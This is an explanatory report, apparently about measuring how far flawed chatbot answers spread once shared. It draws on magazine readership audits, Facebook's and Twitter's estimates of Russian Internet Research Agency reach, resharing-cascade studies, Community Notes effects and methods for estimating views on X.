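The publisher and a research firm submit the survey's design for approval, and the publisher chooses the issue to ask about. AAM's auditors oversee the selection of subscribers, for example every tenth or fiftieth name on the list. The firm draws at least 2,000 names to get at least 300 completed surveys, or 200 if the publication has fewer than 10,000 subscribers. It must offer people an incentive to reply and disclose the response rate and the unweighted results. The auditors check the final tables. The publisher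 can then report a "total projected audience", which is its subscribers plus the other people they pass the magazine to.

The audit makes cheating harder but doesn't remove every bias. If 300 of 2,000 people reply, 85% do not, and subscribers who like the magazine enough to pass it on may be more willing to reply. If one of those 300 reports sending the magazine to 300 colleagues, that reply alone raises the average by one reader per copy. The survey also measures "receivership", so it counts people who receive the magazine whether or not they open it.

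### What carries over to chatbot answers

AI developers need to measure a separate sharing multiplier for each kind of output and each setting. Newswatch's *ABC Says Standard Reader-Per-Copy Number May be Low* (2005) describes how the US circulation auditor accepted a national average of about 2.3 readers per copy but objected when newspaper salespeople applied it to local papers. A multiplier for recipes would be just as unreliable for a ridiculous answer about a politician, which people share as a joke. A ratio from another platform would be unreliable too, such as the figure of just over four that Facebook's 2017 estimate implies for Russian posts.

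Surveys can also measure how much audiences overlap, which separate company records cannot. Levine and colleagues estimated that 917,000 people read The Weekend Australian and 924,000 read the magazine inside it. Because the same respondents answered questions about both, they could also estimate that 658,000 people read both, for a combined audience of 1,183,000. A survey could likewise ask people whether they had seen a particular answer in the chatbot, on X or in the news.

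The comparison with print also fails in other ways. A printed copy can be in only one place at a time, which limits how many people can read it even in a busy waiting room, while a digital copy can be on a million screens at once. Sharing online is also so uneven that an average is a poor guide to any one post. Finally, publishers multiply readers per copy by an audited number of copies, and there is no audited count of screenshots to use instead.

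A developer's count of direct recipients can miss readers too. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share a chatbot account, found that they often read one another's conversations. One participant's colleagues joked about a fortune-telling request they had seen in the shared account. Another participant liked getting information from other people's questions without having to ask. Such an account has several readers, like a household's copy of a magazine.

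### A survey question about passing answers on

No published survey seems to cover how often people pass on chatbot answers. Pollsters mainly ask about use. For example, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week, on how many days and for which tasks.

Several surveys come closer by asking about AI-written messages. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 20% of Americans said they had used AI to write an email. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) found that 46% of 647 Americans in an online sample had used it to write messages within the past two weeks. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* covers AI-generated work that looks finished but is poor or wrong. Of about a thousand US desk workers, 40% believed they had received some in the past month, and 53% admitted that some of what they sent might qualify. BetterUp sells training intended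 to reduce the problem. None of these figures measures how often people share chatbot answers, because drafting an email with AI is different from sending someone a screenshot of medical advice.

A survey should probably question the senders of AI-generated messages, because recipients who don't suspect AI can't report having seen its output. A magazine's readers, by contrast, can usually see its name on the cover. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, people who read an AI-generated message without being told its origin judged the sender much as they would have if a person had written it.

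*“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of chatbot users, includes questions about when, why, how and with whom they shared conversations. A pollster could combine these with the recent-reading and first-reading questions:

1. In the past seven days, have you shown or sent anyone something that an AI chatbot gave you? Please include screenshots, copied text, links and showing someone your screen.
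2. The last time you did this, did you share it with one person, with a group or in a public post?
3. About how many people were in the group, or how many views did the post get?
4. Was that the first time you had shared that particular answer?

These questions would still be open to telescoping, and they would measure the sharing of ordinary answers rather than flawed ones. A developer could do better by adapting the through-the-book method. It could pick flawed answers from its logs, wait a few weeks, then show each one to the user who received it and ask whether that user had passed it on. The logs record the date of the conversation, so the user wouldn't have to remember it.

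Suppose the developer surveys the 2,000 people who received the advice to mix bleach with vinegar, and 300 reply. Of these, 15 passed the answer on, to an average of eight people each. That adds 120 people to the 300 recipients, or 0.4 per recipient, which gives a multiplier of 1.4 if nobody is counted twice. The true multiplier in that example was about 151. The man with the blocked drain would truthfully report sending a screenshot to one friend, and he might never learn that the friend had posted it on X.

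The estimate would be no better if he had posted the screenshot himself and reached the 300,000 people directly. The multiplier would still be 1.4 if he was not among the 300 who replied, but about 1,000, nearly seven times too high, if he was. A survey therefore works best for estimating how often people share answers privately, in conversations and small group chats. For public posts, the developer has to find the copies and add up their views.

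## Facebook's estimate that Russian posts reached 126 million people

A social media company can count many of the copies that outsiders have to search for, because its own servers select the posts that appear in each user's feed. In 2017 the US Congress asked Facebook how far posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had spread. The agency, which had close links to the Russian government, used accounts posing as Americans to post about race, immigration, guns and the 2016 presidential election. *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017) contains the company's figures, which Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, presented to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 31 October and to the Senate Intelligence Committee the next day.

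### From 29 million people to 126 million

The agency had set up about 120 Pages, which are public profiles for organisations and causes, under names such as Blacktivist and Being Patriotic. Between January 2015 and August 2017 it published more than 80,000 posts on them. It also spent about $100,000 on more than 3,000 ads promoting the Pages. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million people in the United States saw at least one ad. About 29 million received posts directly from the Pages in News Feed, the personalised list of stories on Facebook's home page. Users spread the material further by sharing and liking the posts and following the Pages. With that activity included, Facebook's best estimate was that about 126 million people "may have been served" something from the Pages.

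Dividing 126 million by 29 million gives a sharing multiplier of 4.3, so for each person who received posts directly, more than three others received them only through other users. Stretch said that "three times more people" may have been exposed, which is easy to misread. The phrase fits the figures if it means 97 million people on top of the original 29 million, but a reader who took it to mean three times as many would get 87 million.

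The multiplier depends on who counts as the direct audience, which is less clear for a Page than for a chatbot because Facebook may show a Page's posts to people who don't follow it. According to PBS, only some of the 29 million received the posts because they had liked one of the Pages. *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Warner from Senate Intel Open Hearing* (Warner, 2017) puts the Pages' network at more than 3.3 million people, presumably their followers. If those followers were the direct audience, the multiplier would be about 38.

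The 126 million also leaves out Instagram, which Facebook owned and where the agency had posted about 120,000 items. Fortune's *Here's How Many People Saw Russian-Backed Election Posts on Instagram* (2017) reports that Facebook put the possible Instagram audience at about 20 million Americans. The combined audience would be between 126 million and 146 million, depending on how much the two audiences overlapped. The estimate probably also misses screenshots that people uploaded as new posts and any Pages that Facebook had not traced to the agency. Stretch did not explain how Facebook had made the estimate or give a margin of error.

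### Served and seen

Stretch used "served" and "exposed to" interchangeably for stories that Facebook placed in a person's News Feed. A user typically has thousands of stories available each day. Facebook ranks them and serves the average American about 220. People are therefore not served everything posted by those they follow, and they may not read what they are served.

Stretch made a similar point about ads at the House Intelligence Committee's *Russia Investigative Task Force Hearing with Social Media Companies* (2017). He explained that an impression "doesn't necessarily mean that a user stopped and viewed", since it counts anything that passes up the screen as a person scrolls. The committee's chairman had just read out figures for an ad called "Back the Badge", which had 1.3 million impressions and 73,000 clicks, or only about one click for every 18 impressions. A click could simply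 be a like, but it does show that somebody noticed the ad.

The agency also advertised events on Facebook, but far fewer people looked at those. The Washington Times (2018) reported that about 338,300 accounts had viewed the agency's 129 event pages and about 25,800 had marked themselves as interested. The number of accounts that viewed the pages is about 0.3% of 126 million.

Politicians dropped the qualifications almost at once. At the House hearing Adam Schiff, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "at least 126 million Americans were exposed" to the posts, presenting a best estimate as a minimum. He also said that over 11 million had seen the ads during the campaign season, but that figure covered a period extending into 2017, and 56% of the ad impressions came after the election. Another member, André Carson, spoke of Russia injecting identity politics into "the voting decisions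 of at least a hundred million Americans", although Facebook had not estimated how many of the 126 million voted, or how many had received a post before the election.

### One in 23,000 stories

Stretch also said that the agency's material made up about 0.004% of the content in News Feed, or one item in 23,000, which sounds much less alarming. Facebook had served Americans more than 33 trillion stories, so the agency's share would be about 1.4 billion, or an average of about 11 for each of the 126 million people reached. A user received about twenty times that many stories of all kinds on an average day.

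The frequency is an inference that assumes the 1.4 billion servings and the 126 million people cover the same set of posts. Stretch did not say exactly which items the 0.004% included. If it excluded posts that reached people through other users, the servings should be divided by the 29 million people served directly, which gives a frequency of about 49.

The agency's posts could reach a large audience while making up a tiny share of stories because people see so many stories. January 2015 to August 2017 is 32 months, though Stretch called it two years. At 220 stories a day, a daily user would have received about 214,000 stories in that time. One in 23,000 of those is about nine. If the agency's posts had been distributed at random, almost every daily user would have received at least one.

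Facebook had 213 million monthly users in the United States, according to The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half of U.S*, so 126 million is 59% of them. The true share was probably lower, because more than 213 million people must have used Facebook at some point in those 32 months. Many of them would have been occasional users with few chances to see the posts. Even so, a reach of 59% rather than nearly everybody suggests that some people received many of the posts while others received none.

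The 126 million is an estimate of how many people may have come across the operation at least once. The 0.004% is a prevalence figure, which measures how much of Facebook's feed the operation supplied. That share depends on which posts are included in the total. Americans saw 11.1 trillion posts from Pages in the same period, and the agency's 1.4 billion would be about one in 7,700 of those, three times the 0.004% figure.

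Neither number shows how the servings were distributed among people, and clustering matters here as it does for flawed replies. If people notice one story in ten and everyone received 11 of the agency's posts, about 86 million people would have noticed at least one. If instead nine in ten people received a single post and the rest received about a hundred each, only about 24 million would have.

### The same operation on Twitter

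Facebook did not publish the distribution, but researchers measured something close to it on Twitter, where the agency was also active. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. All of these users had agreed to share their account details, so the researchers could collect every post made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, 1.2 billion posts in total. The researchers then picked out the posts from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

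In this study, a respondent was "exposed" to one of the agency's posts if an account they followed posted or retweeted it. The researchers could not tell which posts anyone saw. The 1.2 billion posts come to more than 3,000 per respondent per day, far more than most people could read, so this is a looser standard than Facebook's "served". The study found that 63% of respondents were exposed to at least one of the agency's posts. Applying that share to the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter gives 32 million people.

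Eady and colleagues note that about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter, and conclude that the operation's reach on the two platforms was similar. The comparison is rough because the Facebook figure covers 32 months, compared with eight for Twitter, and uses the stricter standard.

Twitter's headline figure was 288 million views in about ten weeks. That count and the figure of 32 million people cover different periods, and possibly different accounts, so their ratio of nine views per person isn't a reliable frequency to compare with Facebook's 11. At the House hearing, Schiff attributed nearly 300 million views to automated accounts linked to Russia, which he listed separately from the accounts run by the agency's staff.

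Exposure on Twitter was highly concentrated, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of all exposures to the Russian posts and 10% accounting for 98%. The study's totals imply an average of about 450 exposures per respondent over the eight months, but only about ten among the least exposed 90%. Exposure to ordinary political content was less concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for 24% of exposures to posts from national news media and 37% of exposures to posts from politicians. But 1% of this sample is only about 15 people, so the 70% figure could easily have been quite different with another sample.

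Most people saw the posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. By election day, retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposures, so there were four to five total exposures for every one that came directly from the agency's accounts. That ratio is close to Facebook's multiplier of 4.3, but it counts exposures rather than people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The people who received the most posts were also unlikely to be persuaded by them. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably already intended to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent was exposed to about four of the agency's posts a day, but 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

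The researchers compared each person's views in April with their views just before the election. They asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. Respondents with more exposure did not move detectably towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually regarded as small.

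There was no detectable relationship with voting either. The model predicted that exposure lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the top of that range would be roughly 0.16 points across the whole electorate. If all those votes had come from Hillary Clinton, Trump's lead would have grown by about 0.3 points. That is less than his 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, which the study uses for comparison, but slightly more than his 0.2-point lead in Michigan, though Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

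These results are good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users, but they don't prove that the posts had no effect. The study didn't randomly assign who saw the posts, and people who follow accounts that retweet such material differ from people who don't. The estimates depend mainly on the few respondents with heavy exposure, so the same posts might have had a different effect on undecided voters. The study doesn't cover Facebook or the agency's images and videos, and it relies on Twitter's list of accounts, which the researchers could not check.

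Eady and colleagues also suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to weaken their trust in elections. If so, repeating a figure such as 126 million as a count of voters Russia influenced could add to the damage.

### What the companies told users

Facebook gave users a tool that showed which of the agency's Pages they had liked or followed, but it had served the posts to many more people than that. If the Pages had about 3.3 million followers, the tool could have confirmed contact for less than 3% of the 126 million. A woman whose friends had shared fifty of the posts into her feed would have found nothing if she had never liked or followed one of the agency's Pages.

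Twitter emailed people instead of leaving them to check. Twitter (2018) first announced that it was emailing 677,775 people in the United States who had followed one of the agency's accounts, or had liked or retweeted its posts, during the election period. By 31 January it had expanded the notices to about 1.4 million people. BuzzFeed News reported that the larger group included people who had quoted, replied to or mentioned the accounts. This was about 4% of the 32 million in the later academic estimate, and Twitter acknowledged that the notices would not reach "every person that ever saw this content".

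Both companies defined contact by something the user had done. The advantage is that a person who liked a post almost certainly noticed it, whereas many of the 126 million may have scrolled past without reading. But this definition leaves out most of the secondary audience. To notify everyone who had been served the posts, Facebook would have needed a record of whose feeds each post had appeared in over 32 months, and Stretch's testimony does not show whether the company had kept one.

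## What one billion reshared Facebook posts show about spread

Facebook's multiplier of 4.3 for the Russian posts is an average over tens of thousands of them, so it can't show whether most spread a little or a few spread a great deal. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) could look at posts one at a time. Their data cover every post by American adults, Pages and Groups, public or private, that at least one person reshared between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. Reissman, in *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*, puts the total at 1.02 billion posts, published or reshared by more than 110 million users. Earlier studies had generally counted the people who passed a post on without knowing how many saw it, but González-Bailón and colleagues also had Facebook's view counts.

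The academics who led the study worked with researchers at Meta. González-Bailón and colleagues explain in a supplement that Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the text. Meta could request changes only to protect private information or meet its legal obligations. To protect privacy, the academics received detailed data only on posts with at least 100 reshares.

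### Broadcasts and chains

A *cascade* is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it, drawn as a tree. The researchers added a link to the tree whenever someone clicked the reshare button on another person's post. Someone who copies the text or uploads a screenshot starts a separate cascade, so the study misses the connection. The researchers also attributed each reshare to a single source, although the person may have seen the post from several friends first. People who only looked at a post count towards its views but do not appear in the tree.

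Researchers describe a cascade with four measures. *Size* is the number of reshares. *Depth* is the number of steps from the original post to the most distant reshare, and *breadth* is the largest number of reshares at any one depth. *Structural virality* is the average number of steps between all pairs of posts in the cascade.

Suppose the man with the blocked drain posts his screenshot and it gets nine reshares. In a pure broadcast, all nine people reshare it directly from him. In a pure chain, the first person reshares it from him, the second from the first, and so on.

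| Measure | Broadcast | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 9 | 9 |
| Depth | 1 | 9 |
| Breadth | 9 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Each tree has ten posts, including the original, and therefore 45 pairs. In the broadcast, the original is one step from each of the nine reshares, and the other 36 pairs are two steps apart because the path between them runs through the original. The distances add up to 81, and 81 ÷ 45 is 1.8. In the chain they add up to 165, which gives 3.7. For a tree of *n* posts, the general formula is

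structural virality = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2)

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) proposed structural virality as a measure in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* because depth alone can mislead. If a broadcast reaches a million people and has one long branch, it is very deep, although hardly anyone received it through that branch. The structural virality of a pure broadcast stays close to 2 however large it grows.

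None of the four measures counts the audience. The average Page in the Facebook study had about 18,000 followers and the average user had 495 friends, so one reshare by a Page may bring more views than dozens by ordinary users. The shape of the spread does indicate where to look for the audience, since most of it comes from one account in a broadcast, while an analyst has to trace many small accounts in a chain.

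### How few posts grew large

Only 12.1 million of the posts, or 1.2%, reached 100 reshares. These large cascades received 54.5% of all views, so the average large cascade had about 100 times as many views as the average small one. Nearly all large cascades had at least 1,000 views, but only 1.6%, or about 194,000 posts, had a million. That is about one in 5,300 reshared posts. The rate among all Facebook posts must be lower, since the study left out posts that nobody reshared.

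The small cascades still accounted for 45.5% of the views. If chatbot screenshots spread as these posts did, a developer that traced only the viral copies of a flawed answer could miss nearly half of the audience.

Pages started 6.5 million of the large cascades. About 24% of these reached 100,000 views, compared with 8% of the large cascades started by users. At a million views the gap disappears, with 1.8% for Pages and 1.9% for users, so an ordinary person's post that takes off can reach as big an audience as a celebrity's.

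About two-thirds of the large cascades grew for a week or more, although they grew fastest in the first 24 hours. An early count will capture much of the activity but should carry a date, because the total will probably rise.

### How misinformation differed

The study counted a post as misinformation if one of Meta's outside fact-checkers, such as Reuters or PolitiFact, had rated it "false". Meta extends each rating to matching content, such as other posts with the same link. About 114,000 of the large cascades, just under 1%, had this label. One of them, a post about Kamala Harris's position on abortion, got 468,000 reshares. Facebook labelled it false but left it up.

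The true number of false posts was probably higher, because fact-checkers had not rated about 12 million of the large cascades and could not rate politicians' own claims on their Pages. Obscure falsehoods are also likely to be under-represented among the labelled posts, because Facebook suggests posts to fact-checkers using signals that are probably related to how many people see them.

Large misinformation cascades had 682 reshares on average, compared with 919 for all large cascades. They also grew more slowly and passed through longer chains, with fewer reshares at each step. This difference in shape remained when the researchers compared cascades of exactly the same size.

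The lower average mostly reflects who posted the misinformation. Users, who have smaller audiences than Pages, started 89% of the misinformation cascades. Among posts with similar origins, topics and audiences, misinformation had larger cascades than other content. Of the false posts by Pages, 1.4% reached a million views, compared with 0.4% of those by users. But users posted so many more false posts that roughly 400 of theirs reached a million views, compared with fewer than 180 from Pages.

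Facebook's rules may explain the long chains. At the time, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages that had received two false ratings within 90 days, and of Groups that had received three, but it penalised individual users less. Misinformation could therefore still spread from friend to friend even when Pages and Groups could no longer broadcast it. About 1% of users did most of the resharing, according to an estimate from a panel of volunteers.

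Spread also changed sharply within the seven months. Large misinformation cascades drew about 50 million views a day in early July and almost none just before the election on 3 November, then rebounded the day after. They averaged 770 reshares before 9 October, when Facebook was introducing emergency measures, and 495 in the following two months. González-Bailón and colleagues think stricter moderation is the simplest explanation, but they had no comparison group, and Meta did not give them the further details they asked for. Whatever the cause, a multiplier measured in July would have been too high for late October.

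### False news on Twitter

These results differ from those of the best-known study of the subject, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covered about 126,000 cascades of stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people had tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

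In that study, the people "reached" are those who tweeted or retweeted a story. The researchers had no view counts, so the figures don't show how many people saw true or false news, though presumably far more did in both cases. They found the cascades by looking for replies that linked to a fact-checking site, so their sample omits false tweets that nobody challenged this way and includes only true stories that somebody had doubted enough to check.

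False stories also had deeper and more structurally viral cascades, but larger cascades tend to be deeper anyway. When Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, except that false news is more infectious, meaning roughly that people who see it are more likely to pass it on. But the differences in shape between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions persisted after they matched for size.

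The shapes of the Twitter cascades are uncertain. Twitter's data attach every retweet to the original tweet, even if the person found it through somebody else's retweet, so Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer who had retweeted whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under other plausible assumptions. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the new and old reconstructions shared fewer than a fifth of their links. Depth and structural virality changed with the assumptions, but size did not, because it is only a count of the retweets. A cascade's size is therefore more reliable than its shape for estimating an audience from outside a platform.

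### A simple growth model

A simple model shows how resharing multiplies an audience. Suppose that each view leads to a reshare with probability *s*, and each reshare brings *v* new views. Each view then leads to an average of *R* further views, where

*R* = *s* × *v*

A thousand first views lead to 1,000 × *R* more, which lead to 1,000 × *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the sum is

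total views = first views ÷ (1 − *R*)

If one view in 100 leads to a reshare and each reshare brings 50 views, *R* is 0.5 and sharing doubles the number of views. If each reshare brings 90 views, *R* is 0.9 and the total is ten times the initial views. Facebook's multiplier of 4.3 would correspond to an *R* of about 0.77, although it counts people instead of views. At an *R* of 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the cascade tends to keep growing until few people are left who haven't seen the post.

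Small errors in *R* matter much more when *R* is close to 1. An analyst who puts *R* at 0.5, give or take 0.05, gets a multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2. With the same margin around 0.9, the multiplier ranges from 6.7 to 20. Halving the chance that a viewer reshares would reduce the total by a third if *R* is 0.5 and by about 82% if *R* is 0.9.

Even if the analyst knows *R* exactly, chance makes individual results vary widely. If each post gets 90 views, and each view has a 1% chance of leading to a reshare, the average cascade will contain ten posts. But 40% of the originals will get no reshares, and more than half will get at most one. The few that spread widely bring the average up to ten, even though all the originals had the same chance of spreading.

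Real prospects differ, because *v* depends on who reshares a post and falls as more people have already seen it. Platforms use more elaborate versions of the model. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2022) describes one developed at Meta, in which each view triggers an average number of further views that fades with time. It uses 1,889 facts about the post, the Page that published it and people's reactions so far. In a test on 100,000 posts, half of its forecasts of eventual popularity were still wrong by more than 56%. An outsider without Facebook's data would probably do worse.

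### The 98 largest cascades

Famous examples may give misleading values for the model. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 98 of Facebook's largest cascades from mid-2014 to early 2016. The cascades included more than 117 million posts, which over 200 million people viewed more than 4 billion times. That is about 34 views per post and a frequency of about 20 views per person.

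Neither ratio would suit a typical chatbot screenshot. The researchers chose these cascades because they were huge, and only 34 of the 98 consisted of ordinary reshares. Another 56 were frames that people added to their profile pictures, often to support a sports team. The rest included the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people nominated friends to film themselves pouring iced water over their heads. The average number of exposures per participant was about 6 in the nomination cascades, 79 for ordinary reshares and 160 for profile frames. The frequency of 20 counts a person's exposures across all 98 cascades, so the frequency within any one cascade was probably much lower.

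The study also gives a "reproduction number" of about 1.8, which could easily be mistaken for *R*. Entering it in the formula would produce a negative audience. The figure covers only participants whose post at least one other person reshared. Across a whole finished cascade, the average number of reshares per post must be slightly below 1, because every post except the original is a reshare of exactly one other. A cascade with one original and 99 reshares, for example, averages 0.99. If every post brought the same number of views, *R* would also be 0.99 and the multiplier would be 100, but nobody could have known that until the cascade ended.

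### What a correction changes

A correction can make people less likely to share a post. On X, formerly Twitter, users can propose a Community Note, a short correction that X attaches to a misleading post once enough people with differing views have rated the note helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X attached notes to 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without an attached note into a comparison that closely matched the post's views, reposts and other measures until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and the comparison afterwards.

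In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than they otherwise would have. Measured from the time of posting, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. The posts averaged 2.73 million views with notes and would have averaged 2.89 million without them. These figures imply that about 59% of the views and three-quarters of the reposts came before the note appeared.

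Notes that arrived sooner prevented a larger share of a post's reposts:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

A note that arrived on the second day still cut later reposting by more than a third, but there was little reposting left to prevent. After 47 hours, old posts gained 13.6% more views than expected, possibly because notes drew attention to them. Slaughter and colleagues caution that the comparison between early and late notes is not causal, because posts that get a quick note may differ in other ways. X has sped up the system since 2023, so notes may now prevent more reposting.

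Notes made cascades shallower, but no narrower, than others that grew by the same amount. This suggests that a note does more to discourage people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than those who get it directly from the author. If so, a correction attached to a chatbot screenshot would mainly limit its spread beyond the poster's followers.

An analyst who assumed that views had fallen in line with reposts would have estimated the fall in total views at 11.6%, about twice the true figure. There is also no standard number of views per repost. The posts with notes averaged about 1,400 views per repost, roughly forty times the 34 views per post in the large Facebook cascades. The two ratios come from different platforms and kinds of content, but someone who had seen only one could take it for a reasonable rule of thumb.

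### Why an average multiplier misleads

Large cascades are so rare that a modest sample can miss them. Suppose a developer finds 10,000 copies of flawed answers on a social network, checks the views on 100 chosen at random and multiplies the total by 100. If views are distributed as in the Facebook study, there is a 30% chance that none of the 100 is a large cascade. In that case the developer will typically estimate the audience at less than half its true size. If the sample includes a post with ten million views, the estimate will be far too high.

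A bigger sample helps less than one might expect when estimating average spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied public photos on Facebook that had at least five reshares. Of the photos that reached any given number of reshares, about half went on to double it. If that rule held exactly for 1,000 copies that had each reached 10 reshares, about 500 would reach 20, 250 would reach 40, and one would reach about 10,000. The median would be 20 reshares and the average about 70. Among 100,000 copies, the median would still be 20, but the largest would reach about a million. The average would rise to about 115, only because the larger sample would include rarer, more widely shared copies.

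Spread also varied by type of poster, which the average doesn't show. In the same study, 11% of the photos that Pages posted reached 100 reshares, compared with 2% of those that users posted. Even separate uploads of the same photo produced cascades of very different sizes. A multiplier therefore depends on more than the content, so a developer can't work out how far a screenshot spread just by judging how funny or shocking it is.

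An average can still help estimate the total audience of many flawed outputs, since the true average times the number of items is the true total. The safest way to get that average is to search for the largest copies and count their views individually, then sample the rest. A random sample alone could miss the few biggest posts, and counting only those would leave out the small ones, which accounted for nearly half of the views on Facebook. For a single notorious answer, though, an average drawn mostly from posts that barely spread would be far too low.

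## Estimating views on X from outside the company

To estimate how far copies of a flawed answer have spread, a researcher has to find the copies and learn how many views each had. On X, anyone can read the view count under most posts. But some posts have no count, copies are hard to find, and outsiders can't see how many different people the views came from. Researchers estimate the missing figures from simulations, follower counts, likes and reposts.

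### X's view counter

X counts a view only if the viewer is logged in, according to X's help page, so the count leaves out people without an account who open a link to a post. Older posts, posts in X's Communities and posts shared only with a Circle have no view count.

According to X's developer documentation, a video that appears in several posts has a single view count covering all of them. An analyst who added up the video's count from fifty posts would count every view fifty times. Authors can see more detailed figures for their own posts, but only for posts from the past 30 days. A regulator who wants those figures for a viral screenshot therefore needs help from the person who posted it within 30 days of posting.

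Reading view counts one post at a time is slow. In 2023, X withdrew the free service that academics had used to download its data (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Many researchers now rely on data that others collected earlier or gathered with their own software.

### Simulating the feed

One such collection contains 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, with the number of impressions for each. The average was 2,108, but the median was 17. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) used it to build a simulator of X's recommendations, to find out whether posts linking to unreliable websites would lose exposure if X ranked posts differently. They needed a simulator because recorded views show only what happened under X's actual rules.

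X published much of its ranking code in 2023. Its system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao trained a smaller model to make similar predictions from 18 facts about a post and its author, such as the length of the text and the number of followers. They then calculated

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 2 × P(quote) + P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like)

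where P is the predicted probability of each reaction. The weight for quotes was their own choice, because X had not published one. The score determines the exposure:

exposure = 100.9 × score ÷ median score, up to a maximum of 50,000

The simulator gives a post with three times the median score about 303 exposures, spread over 24 hours. Li and Gao chose 100.9 to make the number of replies realistic, not to match recorded views, so the results are better for comparing posts than for counting their views.

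Li and Gao checked the simulator by comparing its exposures with the recorded impressions of 18,884 original posts. They had labelled each post as low or high credibility based on the websites it linked to.

| Measure | Recorded impressions | Simulated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Average for low-credibility posts ÷ average for high-credibility posts | 0.334 | 0.372 |
| Low-credibility posts' share of the total | 20.6% | 22.1% |
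| Share of the total going to the top tenth of posts | 98.1% | 82.5% |
| 90th percentile ÷ median | 19.8 | 14.3 |

The simulator's ratio between the two classes was close to the recorded ratio, but this was an easy test to pass. A few huge posts dominate the recorded averages, so the 95% interval for the recorded ratio runs from 0.223 to 0.508. A simulated ratio of 0.25 or 0.5 would also have fitted.

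The simulator did worse at reproducing how concentrated views were. In the records, the average post in the top tenth had about 465 times as many views as the average post in the other nine-tenths, but in the simulation it had only 42 times as many. An analyst who knew the true total and divided it among the posts in the simulated proportions would give the top tenth as a group 16% too few views, and the rest about nine times as many as they actually had.

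The error for a single viral post could be far larger than 16%. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no post can score more than 17, the sum of the weights. The simulator also fixes a post's exposure at the start, so reposts bring no new views. On the real platform they do, and some of those views lead to more reposts. If one copy of the drain screenshot had 900,000 views, the cap would limit the simulator's estimate to 50,000, less than 6% of the true figure.

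Li and Gao also gave up some accuracy on extreme posts when they simulated reactions. A few enormous reply counts made the simulator fit ordinary posts badly, so they dropped the largest 5% of non-zero counts before measuring how much the counts varied. This suited their goal of comparing typical posts under different ranking rules, but someone investigating a notorious chatbot answer needs accuracy on the extreme posts.

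### Adding up followers

A much simpler method is to assume that everyone who follows an account sees what it posts. Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets*, which covered 408 million messages from 2020 to 2023. They defined the exposure of a set of messages as the sum of the posters' follower counts at the time of posting. Follower counts were the best indicator available because the messages were collected within moments of being posted, before anyone could like or repost them.

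By this measure, messages linking to unreliable sources made up 5.7% of the total and 5.6% of the exposure. Messages about scientific papers made up 1.54% of the total but only 0.28% of the exposure, because the people who shared them had fewer followers.

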